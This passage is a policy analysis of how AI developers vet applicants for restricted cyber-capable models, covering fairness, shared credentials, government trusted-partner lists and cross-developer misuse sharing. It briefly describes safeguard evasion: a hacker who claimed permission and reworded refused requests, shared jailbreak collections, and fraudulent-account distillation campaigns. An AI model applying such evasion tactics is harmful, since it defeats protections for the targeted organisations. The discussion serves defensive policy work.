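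In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial products. Using 11 datasets, they compared three rival systems for each of three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If those errors were unrelated, all three systems would have failed together on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

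Improving one product did little for the people whom every product failed. When a system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on items that both its rivals had got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the possible improvement. Similarly, if OpenAI relaxed a vetting rule, most of the newly approved people might already have access through Anthropic.

None of these experiments involved AI access, so their numbers don't measure how often developers refuse the same honest people. The researchers could also check the models' predictions against correct answers, while a developer rarely learns whether someone it refused was honest. Some people should fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a would-be lawyer who hasn't passed the bar exam, and a ransomware gang is an even clearer case. H would have to cover only honest applicants to be useful here.

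Toups and colleagues argue that going from no acceptances to one usually matters much more than going from one to two. This argument applies well to AI access. A penetration tester with access to Anthropic's models would probably like access to OpenAI's as well, but she can do much of her work without it.

Hedden and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Using different algorithms changes only who those ten are. This argument assumes a fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms will let more people in if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold.

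Access to AI is mostly a threshold case, because approving one researcher doesn't use up another's place. There are exceptions, such as the spring of 2026, when computing power for Mythos Preview was short. In this respect, the worry about exclusion is stronger for AI access than for hiring. But being refused a hacking tool matters less to most people than being refused a job, and a refused researcher can use an open-weight model for some of her work.

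### Size, wealth and nationality

A developer can legitimately favor large organizations because they may protect more people with the tool, or because their size may be evidence that they will use it safely. Project Glasswing mainly reflects the first reason. Anthropic chose its launch partners, including the nonprofit Linux Foundation, because billions of people depend on their software. This is a good reason to serve such organizations first, but not to keep refusing smaller ones once there is enough access for everyone.

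Treating a company's size as evidence of trustworthiness needs more scrutiny. Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms requires two certified testers, so a one-person company can't use it. That company could still qualify with a recent CVE credit, which depends more on skill than on money. In-house teams can substitute a paid bug bounty program at least a year old for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but both cost money, and a small company with good security may have neither.

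These requirements are defensible to the extent that meeting them shows how well an organization protects its accounts and supervises its staff. They become unfair when a small applicant could show this with cheaper evidence that the developer refuses to consider.

Google's requirement that applicants be Cloud customers is harder to connect to risk. An existing account may help Google verify an applicant's identity and monitor use, but buying computing from Amazon doesn't make a careful organization more dangerous.

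Subsidies address only the price of access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organizations to seek cheaper access, but an expression of interest doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model. Anthropic has launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. An open-source maintainer who qualifies for such help may still lack the credentials for a higher tier.

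The complaint about nationality has the clearest support in the rules. OpenAI can't approve an account in a region where Daybreak is unavailable, even if the applicant has a good record. It attributes this to its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. A developer may find documents from some countries hard to check, but that difficulty would justify asking for different evidence, where it exists, before excluding a whole region.

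Governments impose some restrictions by nationality. The US directive in June, for example, did so without considering individual records. A common standard among American developers wouldn't remove such a rule, and might well include the same restriction.

### Refusals without reasons

Creel and Hellman write that explanations make it harder for a decision-maker to hide discrimination, let people correct false information, and tell them what to improve. The researcher in the forum thread needed the chance to correct a mistake. If the researcher was refused for accidentally applying through the wrong route, a single sentence from Support might have solved the problem.

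Developers have good reason to keep some details of a refusal secret, because a fraudster who learns which document looked forged can produce a better one. But this doesn't justify withholding the reason for every refusal. A fraudster gains almost nothing from learning that an applicant's region is ineligible or that two of her applications conflict.

OpenAI already makes a similar distinction when it withdraws access. If a user's plan or security settings no longer qualify, the notice identifies what changed so the user can fix it. But OpenAI Support won't give details of the checks behind a failed verification. Applicants can use Anthropic's published evidence lists to find many of the weaknesses in their applications in advance, but they can't learn from a list that a reviewer misread a certificate.

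When OpenAI doesn't give reasons, other unfairness is also hard to prove. Two teammates who get different answers can't tell whether it applied its rule inconsistently or found a relevant difference between them.

### Competition among security firms

Axios reported in June that security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators were scrambling to get frontier AI into their products and workflows. Organizations were lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the company had a formal program or a launch date for one. The lobbying shows that access was valuable and that applicants thought persuasion might help, but not that persuasion worked. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each of the roughly 150 new organizations would have to meet security requirements.

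Approved firms have since used their access commercially. *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, now offers small and medium-sized businesses protection against flaws that AI discovers, through the companies that manage those businesses' technology. The network company Akamai, a member of OpenAI's partner program, has said it is considering how the technology could improve its own products.

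Acceptance can also be good publicity. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) is a news story about one security vendor's admission to Anthropic's program. A refused competitor can't advertise the same approval, even if its staff are just as good.

ABI Research, an analyst firm, argues that limiting Mythos Preview to giant software and security companies further entrenches their market power. This is plausible, but ABI offers no measurement of lost sales or higher prices to support it. In June, Axios treated it as an open question whether approved users would build products that others couldn't match. Glasswing partners have found many flaws since then, but that total doesn't show how many their excluded competitors could have found with other models.

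A firm that passes a fair and relevant test can profit from the result without wronging its rivals. Rivals have a stronger complaint when the test was unfair, or when there was no test they could take. During Glasswing's first months, a small security vendor could lose business to an invited competitor without having failed a review.

Access for large vendors can also help small businesses while hurting small vendors. A dentist's office that would never qualify for Mythos may benefit from CrowdStrike's service, but if it buys that service, the independent consultant who used to protect it loses a client.

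### Aspen Digital's case against private decisions

Four Comcast employees (Garg, Chernow, Dev and Davis) combine several of these concerns in a paper for Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program. They compare today's access decisions to the early years of vulnerability research, when people who reported flaws were treated as attackers and companies could learn of a flaw from a public post. Common disclosure rules eventually gave researchers some protection and companies time to fix flaws. Garg and colleagues accept that developers have broad discretion over their products, but think that developers can become gatekeepers for whole markets when their access decisions are opaque.

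The paper's main safety concern is gaps in coverage. No single developer knows all the technology that phone networks, power systems, factories and banks use, so its choices may leave an entire sector waiting for access. Glasswing's launch partners give this concern some support, since they included Cisco and Broadcom, which make networking equipment, but no phone carrier or power utility. The gap may have been temporary, since Anthropic also admitted other organizations and later expanded the project. Google DeepMind now lists telecommunications services among its high-priority defenders. Garg and colleagues don't identify a system that stayed vulnerable because its operator lacked access.

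They also argue that private selection distorts markets and creates mistrust. An excluded company can't tell whether a developer considered it risky or irrelevant, or preferred firms it already knew. The forum thread shows how frustrating this guesswork can be, though it concerns an individual rather than a company. Anthropic's published criteria have since removed some of it.

Their last concern is that developers, without coordination, may release capabilities faster than defenders can use them, which would make repairs more expensive and might slow progress. This could happen even with a perfectly fair selection process, because an approved defender may still lack the staff to repair everything the model finds.

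Comcast is a large communications company, so it has an interest in early access for infrastructure operators. The eligibility rules that Garg and colleagues favor would suit Comcast better than they would an independent researcher. That interest is a reason to check their examples and priorities carefully, but it doesn't affect whether their point about coverage is right.

### If every developer used the same rules

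Developers can reply that they are private companies and may choose their customers. This is a fairly strong defense of a single refusal, and Creel and Hellman's account of isolated decisions supports it. It is weaker when a few companies control the best tools in a profession. Developers also ask the public to accept private gatekeeping because it reduces risk, so outsiders can reasonably ask whether the developers' criteria track risk.

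Another reply is that varied rules give people second chances. The researcher whom OpenAI refused could keep using Claude. But second chances aren't equally available. Hedden and Raghavan point out that in matching markets, submitting more applications helps when decision-makers use different algorithms, and wealthier people can usually submit more. A firm with compliance staff can prepare three sets of documents more easily than a consultant who has to stop paid work to do it.

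If OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's rules word for word and applied them to comparable models, they would remove the inequality that inconsistent standards cause, in which an applicant loses access at one company because of a requirement that another doesn't have. The teammates could still get different answers, because reviewers and software make mistakes under any rule.

The criteria would be no fairer than before. The eight-month-old testing firm, for example, would fail the one-year requirement at all three companies unless it had a credential that exempted it. Independent researchers still could not get exploit-development access. The common text would not require OpenAI to explain a refusal more fully, since Anthropic's rules don't promise reasons either. A refused security vendor would be at a greater disadvantage, because its approved competitors could use all three companies'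 restricted models while it could use none.

A uniform rule has one advantage for fairness. Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias is easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, and the same should be true of a single published rule. If outsiders showed that the one-year requirement excluded honest firms without stopping many criminals, correcting it would help applicants everywhere. Until then, though, a wrongly refused applicant couldn't turn to another company, so having a way to appeal would matter much more than it does now.

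## Proposals for shared vetting standards

Developers could standardize parts of their vetting without adopting identical rules. They could agree on names for access tiers, minimum criteria for applicants, what counts as proof of identity and profession, or whether to approve each applicant. The more they share, the less their decisions will differ, but an applicant whom one developer misjudges will also have fewer chances of a separate assessment by another.

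| What developers share | Who would write the rule | Who would check compliance | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for access tiers | A standards body or industry forum | Anyone who compares the published rules | Everything about who gets access |
| Minimum criteria | A forum of developers, users and government, or experts in the field | The forum's convener or an outside auditor | Any stricter criteria, and every individual case |
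| Evidence of identity and profession | An accredited verification body | The organization that accredits it | What the evidence unlocks, and when to withdraw access |
| The decision itself | A government or a joint panel | A court, legislature or appeals body, if there is one | Whether to take part, and how closely to monitor users |

The proposals published in 2026 settle some of these points and leave others open.

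### A common vocabulary

With common terms, applicants could see before they apply that Anthropic's lowest tier reduces refusals on the company's strongest security model and OpenAI's doesn't.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, has published a fairly detailed vocabulary, though for a different group of people. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, deal with outside evaluators, who test closed models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and adopted three levels of access from earlier work by Charnock and colleagues:

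- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends requests, sees the outputs and gets basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings and may train it further on new data.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can inspect everything, including the weights and training data.

These levels don't transfer well to customers, because nearly every vetted customer would be at AL1. An analyst who checks a reported flaw and a tester who develops an exploit both send requests and read answers, but the safeguards let through different requests for each. A vocabulary for customers would therefore need terms for the permitted work, the systems a user may test and the models included. Developers could describe their current tiers in those terms without changing any decisions.

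RUSI's security advice transfers better. Hurel and colleagues concluded that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose make other attacks worse at every level. They recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, regular checks on who still has access, and a set procedure for ending it. A testing firm needs these controls as much as an evaluator does. The severity ratings behind the advice rest mostly on expert judgment, which Hurel and colleagues want to refine with data from real access agreements.

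Developers can share a definition while setting their own policies. For example, the FIDO2 standard specifies how a security key must work, but each developer decides whether to require its users to have one.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

In a paper for Aspen Digital, Garg and colleagues propose public rules on who gets early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. They call this Responsible Advanced Access and base it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the affected company privately and gives it time to fix the problem.

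That practice developed over decades, beginning in the late 1980s, when a center for coordinating responses to computer emergencies opened at Carnegie Mellon University. Similar teams followed, and together they launched the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). An international standard for disclosure came later. Garg and colleagues argue that predictable rules helped create a market for paid bounties and sped up security work, because discoveries led to repairs instead of panic.

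A public framework for access would have to answer five questions:

1. Who is eligible? Garg and colleagues favor organizations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology puts them in a good position to find important flaws.
2. What must participants do? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, and share lessons promptly through existing channels.
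3. In what order do they get access? A phased release would let early participants sort their findings and begin repairs before the capability spreads.
4. Who convenes and coordinates? Candidates include a national advisory committee on security and telecommunications, the councils that represent individual infrastructure sectors, and meetings led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
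5. Who defines the rules? Garg and colleagues want explicit terms of use, thresholds for misuse, responsibility for enforcement and consequences fixed in advance.

The fifth answer describes what the rules should contain but doesn't name who should write them. Garg and colleagues also don't say who would check that a developer had followed the rules, and they don't propose an appeal for refused applicants. They don't want a new licensing regime, so developers would presumably keep the final say. They are more specific than most about cost. Early access forces infrastructure operators to pay for repairs sooner, and they suggest that governments may need to help, as governments sometimes have with disclosed flaws.

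The comparison with disclosure works well as an argument for openness, because a developer can publish its criteria while restricting a capability, just as a company can publish its disclosure policy while keeping a flaw secret. But disclosure rules govern what people do with a flaw they have already found, not who may look for one, so an independent researcher can report a flaw without anyone's approval. Under Aspen's eligibility criteria, that researcher would probably be near the end of the queue, because no public service depends on her. The criteria mainly rank applicants by importance, so developers would still need a way to tell honest applicants from malicious ones.

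### Matching proof to risk in biology

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which covers evidence in more detail. The framework applies to tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. It sorts them into four risk levels and calls for more evidence at each higher level.

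| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
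| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also have a reason for access has to prove their identity more firmly, for example with a government ID or a video call, and show through publications or conference participation that they belong to the scientific community. To vet a specific project, the developer reviews grant documents or the institution's oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

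The requirements drop by one level when a tool runs on the host's servers, because the host can monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place. A researcher who wants the gene therapy tool can therefore use it online with an institutional email address, but needs more evidence to download it.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the customer screening done by companies that make DNA to order. For dangerous sequences, those companies often also ask an institution's biosafety officer to sign. The framework isn't binding. Each developer assigns its own tools to risk levels, and many lack the expertise for a full assessment, so two developers could put similar tools at different levels. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who follow suitable procedures, which would give small laboratories a practical reason to join.

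The framework could allow wider access than the current commercial rules. Independent biologists currently have no published way to get access to GPT-Rosalind. If OpenAI treated it as a level 4 tool, they might qualify to use it online with a government ID, some publications and membership of a relevant scientific group.

Small developers would struggle to run the checks for the higher levels, especially where staff change often. Carter and Butchello suggest that shared platforms could host many tools and verify each user consistently.

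### A credential that travels

Anthropic already relies on other organizations' checks when it accepts CREST accreditation or FIRST membership as evidence for Red Team Access. A portable credential would extend this approach to applicants without such evidence, and several developers could use the same result.

Suppose the two-person, eight-month-old testing firm applies to an accredited verification body. The body checks the partners' passports and professional certificates, calls the client who gave them a reference, and reads the contract that authorized the test. It also inspects the firm's login controls, which Anthropic currently accepts without checking.

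The body then issues a digital credential that lists the facts it has confirmed. The credential covers authorized penetration tests by these two people and expires after a year. Developers check a public register to see whether the credential is still valid, both before they grant access and regularly afterward.

The firm prepares its documents once, but each developer still decides separately how much weight to give the credential. Anthropic might accept it in place of the one-year registration requirement and give the firm Red Team Access. OpenAI might accept it in place of Persona's business check, but still run its own suitability review and direct client work to the Partner Program. Google might treat it as evidence of a good security history, but still serve power companies first.

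Four months later, one partner leaves. The body updates the credential to show a single tester, and each developer applies its own rules to the change. Anthropic, which requires two certified testers, might reduce the firm's access, while OpenAI might not. If the body instead suspends the credential by mistake, the firm can correct the record in one place, but it may lose access at all three companies while it waits. The body would therefore need to give reasons and decide appeals quickly.

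The effect on safety depends on whether developers require the credential or merely accept it. If it is optional, a malicious applicant can still use the older routes, so it mainly helps honest applicants with thin records. If every developer requires it, nobody gets in without first satisfying the body. Suppose, for illustration, that the body wrongly certifies 4% of malicious applicants and that each of three developers independently approves half of the malicious applicants who hold a credential. The share who get access somewhere is then

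0.04 × (1 − 0.5³) = 3.5%

If every developer requires a credential from the same vetting body, a dishonest applicant's chance of gaining access is no higher than the body's error rate, however careless the developers are. But an honest applicant whom the body refuses has no access anywhere, much as she would if the developers made one common decision. Developers would do better to make the credential optional until they know how often the body refuses honest people.

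In another form of mutual recognition, developers would accept one another's approvals. For example, OpenAI might admit any firm that has Anthropic's Red Team Access. This would be quick to set up, but an applicant could go first to the developer that asks the fewest questions and then use its approval at the others. A stricter developer could avoid this by accepting only the facts the others have verified, such as a registration number, and making its own decision.

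OpenAI already supports reusable evidence from assessments of models, infrastructure and applications, but its proposals don't cover customers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria, so that third parties can check conformity and other organizations can reuse the results. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI and a network of national institutions that recognize each other's evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI also helped to found, has published guidance on outside assessments of models. Developers could use the same institutions to accredit a body that verifies applicants, but OpenAI doesn't propose this.

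### The government's trusted partners

The closest thing to a common list of approved users comes from the US government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability.
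- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The order does not name any partners, and its only guidance on selecting them is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Another provision directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

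The list usually associated with the order has a different legal basis, a Commerce Department export control issued on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce letter cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" two weeks later. According to GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*, companies on the approved list no longer needed an export license for the model, even for employees who weren't US citizens, but other companies still did.

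*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the list of approved companies and institutions at more than 100. GovCon Wire noted that the Commerce Department gave neither a number nor its criteria. An unnamed source told GDN Online that many of the approved companies already belonged to Project Glasswing. If so, the government partly endorsed a selection that Anthropic had made for its own purposes, which made any mistakes in that selection harder to correct.

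The export controls ended by July 1, so the June list probably has little legal force today, but the idea of trusted partners remains. The administration completed the framework in early August but planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the framework was still unpublished on October 13. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June list carried over, how many partners there are now, or how a company would join them. Companies evidently want to join, since The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

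The list probably matters most in the weeks before a model's wider release. After that, the developers' own programs take over.

Participation is formally voluntary, but how much discretion developers keep is disputed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order and served as a warning to others. Conner, who also wrote this article, gives a hypothetical example in which one political party gets early access before an election and the other gets none. Secret criteria would make such favoritism hard to detect. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive,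 Sam Altman, told employees that a release limited at the government's request was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The rules for access to models can be public even when information about the models is secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and points to export controls as a precedent, since the government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing partners, give developers a written explanation of each decision, and let them appeal to another government authority. Applicants who are refused access also need an explanation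 and an appeal, since De Mooy observes that smaller firms and researchers don't have the standing to negotiate.

### Weak minimums and interested rule-makers

If every developer has to agree to a minimum standard, it may be no stricter than the most reluctant developer will accept. Developers with tougher rules might then relax them, because having followed an industry standard gives a company a defense if a customer causes harm. The standard should therefore state that it is only a minimum, and an outside auditor could publish which developers exceed it. A shared vocabulary for vetting avoids this problem because it doesn't set how strict developers must be.

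Credentials are similarly weak if several verification bodies compete for fees, because applicants would favor the most lenient one. An accrediting organization could test each body by sending it applications with forged documents, which would also help estimate how often it accepts false applications.

Companies with a stake in the outcome helped produce several of these proposals. Google supported RUSI's project, OpenAI helped found Appia, and Comcast employs the four people behind Aspen's questions. Their involvement is partly necessary, since a standard that developers won't use has little value, but it also matters who is absent. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies saw the White House framework's rules in advance, while open-source developers largely did not.

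Established security firms could also use a credential to keep out new competitors. For example, requiring three years' trading history would exclude every new firm, though it might also stop a few criminals. To reduce this risk, the body that writes the requirements could give seats to small firms and be required to accept cheaper proof when it is equally informative.

### Foreign and independent applicants

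Carter and Butchello found that common measures of legitimacy favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess the evidence. A shared standard could make the bias worse by applying the same narrow test everywhere. It could also reduce the bias if it relied on local verification bodies, since one in Nairobi can judge a Kenyan registration document better than a reviewer in San Francisco.

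The verifier's location also affects trust. Some foreign scientists might find it hard to take part in a shared platform run by a US national laboratory. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out that researchers may not want to identify themselves if their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A body that confirms an applicant's profession without passing on her research topics would partly address this concern.

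A credential can't override a government's restrictions. Anthropic described the organizations that regained Mythos 5 in June as US organizations, so a foreign employee of one of them could use the model, but an equally careful foreign company could not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any allied governments would qualify as trusted partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until the US had reviewed them. AISI has since published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it hasn't lost access altogether, but an independent researcher abroad has far less influence than a government institute.

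### Developers who stay outside

The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Some gaps may be deliberate, since Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

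Some proposals depend on wide membership much more than others. A shared credential is useful even if only two developers accept it, because the testing firm has one fewer set of documents to prepare. A joint decision to refuse an applicant achieves much less with two members, because a third developer with a comparable model can still approve that applicant.

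## How developers share information on misuse and banned users

When a developer bans a user for misuse, other developers would want to know before approving the same person. AI developers already share information about attack methods and technical signs of misuse, but nothing they have published about this sharing shows that they also exchange the identities of banned users.

That gap may matter. The young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies used both Claude and GPT-5.2, so Anthropic and OpenAI each held part of the evidence against him.

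### From methods to names

Developers could share four kinds of information about misuse:

| What developers share | Example | What another developer can do with it | Whom a mistake can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of misuse | A wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards | Test its own models and block the wording | Honest users whose requests look similar |
| Threat indicators | A network address, or a burst of near-identical requests | Search its records for the same activity | Anyone who uses the same address |
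| Account identifiers | An email address, phone number or payment card | Find the banned user's other accounts | The owner of the email address or card |
| Named persons | A name and date of birth, with the reason for the ban | Recognize the person behind new account details | The person named, or someone with the same details |

Suppose Anthropic had banned the man in Addis Ababa and wanted to warn OpenAI. It could describe his method of claiming to have permission and rewording any request the model refused. OpenAI could then watch for that pattern among all its users, including criminals nobody had caught yet, but it couldn't identify him from that alone. His network address would narrow the search, though he might share it with thousands of customers of the same mobile carrier. OpenAI could find him by his email address if he had used the same one at both companies. If he had ever shown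 an identity document, his name and date of birth could identify him even after he changed his email address, phone and payment card.

Sharing more personal information makes a returning user easier to recognize, but it also intrudes more on that person's privacy. A description of a jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's safeguards) need not reveal anything about anyone, while a name shared with the reason for a ban is an accusation that can follow a person from company to company. Developers can get much of the general protection by sharing methods, and they need personal data mainly to stop particular people from coming back.

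### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
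- Threats are attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about potential threat actors, routes of attack and cyber-threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in hacking or the development of biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published two accounts of how the agreement works. One of them, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in hacking and biology. This could make the developers' safeguards more alike even without an agreement on which users to approve.

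The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names the six participants in its information exchange: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, detecting threats and profiling threat actors. The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports to governments, because companies will share less if each disclosure could bring a penalty. The paper calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. But it doesn't report how many items were shared or attacks stopped, so outsiders can't judge how large those improvements were.

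The category of threats may also leave out some of the users who matter most to vetting, because it covers attacks on the models themselves. A criminal who lies to get into a trusted access program arguably gains unauthorized access. A genuine tester who passes every check and later uses the model to steal from a bank is harder to include, because she had permission to use the model and attacked the bank's systems, not the model.

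"Potential threat actors" could include a banned user, so the agreement may allow members to identify one. The Forum hasn't reported in any of these publications that members do this. The exchange of indicators doesn't show that they do, because a company can share a network address without knowing or revealing who used it.

Some of the same companies share information about other kinds of abuse. Meta and Microsoft have used shared account details to act against child sexual exploitation, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* describes a commitment by 11 companies, including OpenAI, to share signs of scams, such as fraudulent web addresses and patterns of impersonation. Developers therefore have some practice in sharing sensitive data, but these programs don't cover a user Anthropic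 has banned for developing exploits.

### Cooperation against adversarial distillation

The most detailed public account of misuse across developers concerns adversarial distillation, which is training a model on another developer's outputs in violation of that developer's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

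Developers can rarely identify such a campaign from a single request. Many customers ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but they don't send tens of thousands of variations of that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses and data about the requests. In some cases, industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

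Indicators were probably more useful here than a list of banned accounts would have been. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A list of bans would have gone out of date almost immediately, but a shared payment method can link accounts that no developer has banned yet. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

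Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most. This is some evidence that people lie to get into programs for researchers, though the company didn't publish how many had succeeded.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD, said the companies had announced the cooperation, which goes further than Bloomberg's sourcing supports. FDD also argued that antitrust law makes the companies cautious about what they share.

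Rival developers have more reason to cooperate against distillation than against other misuse, because a developer loses business when a competitor copies its model, while other misuse mostly hurts outsiders. The April cooperation is therefore weak evidence that developers would be as willing to warn one another about a dangerous customer.

Some copying doesn't require a fraudulent account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop than a direct attack. The sellers may be ordinary customers with nothing suspicious in their records.

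### Government channels

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). It would be the first such center to serve a particular technology rather than a sector of critical infrastructure. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats with each other and with the government, which could then warn businesses that run essential services.

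Progress on the center was slow. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had no timeline for it, though agencies were reviewing a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) dates his remarks to February 3. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to build a parallel group. By then, the Forum's members had been sharing information for almost a year.

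In July 2026 the administration set up a different group to connect AI developers with providers of essential services. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), its members share the software vulnerabilities they discover so that they don't duplicate one another's work. The group is broader than the Forum in that it includes developers of open-source models, but its announced task doesn't include sharing information on users.

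The government's plans were still unsettled in November. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new task force, and experts warned that this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that no rule had been adopted. A 2015 law that authorizes companies to share cyber-threat indicators, and protects them from some lawsuits when they do, is due to lapse on December 11. If Congress lets it lapse, developers may become more hesitant to share even the less personal information.

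### A ban exchange, step by step

An exchange of bans would need some way to pass on a warning without passing on the decision itself. Here is how one might work, in a hypothetical case with invented evidence grades:

1. Anthropic bans a penetration tester at an approved firm. Its monitoring shows that she used Claude to break into a clinic's network, which her client's contract doesn't mention.
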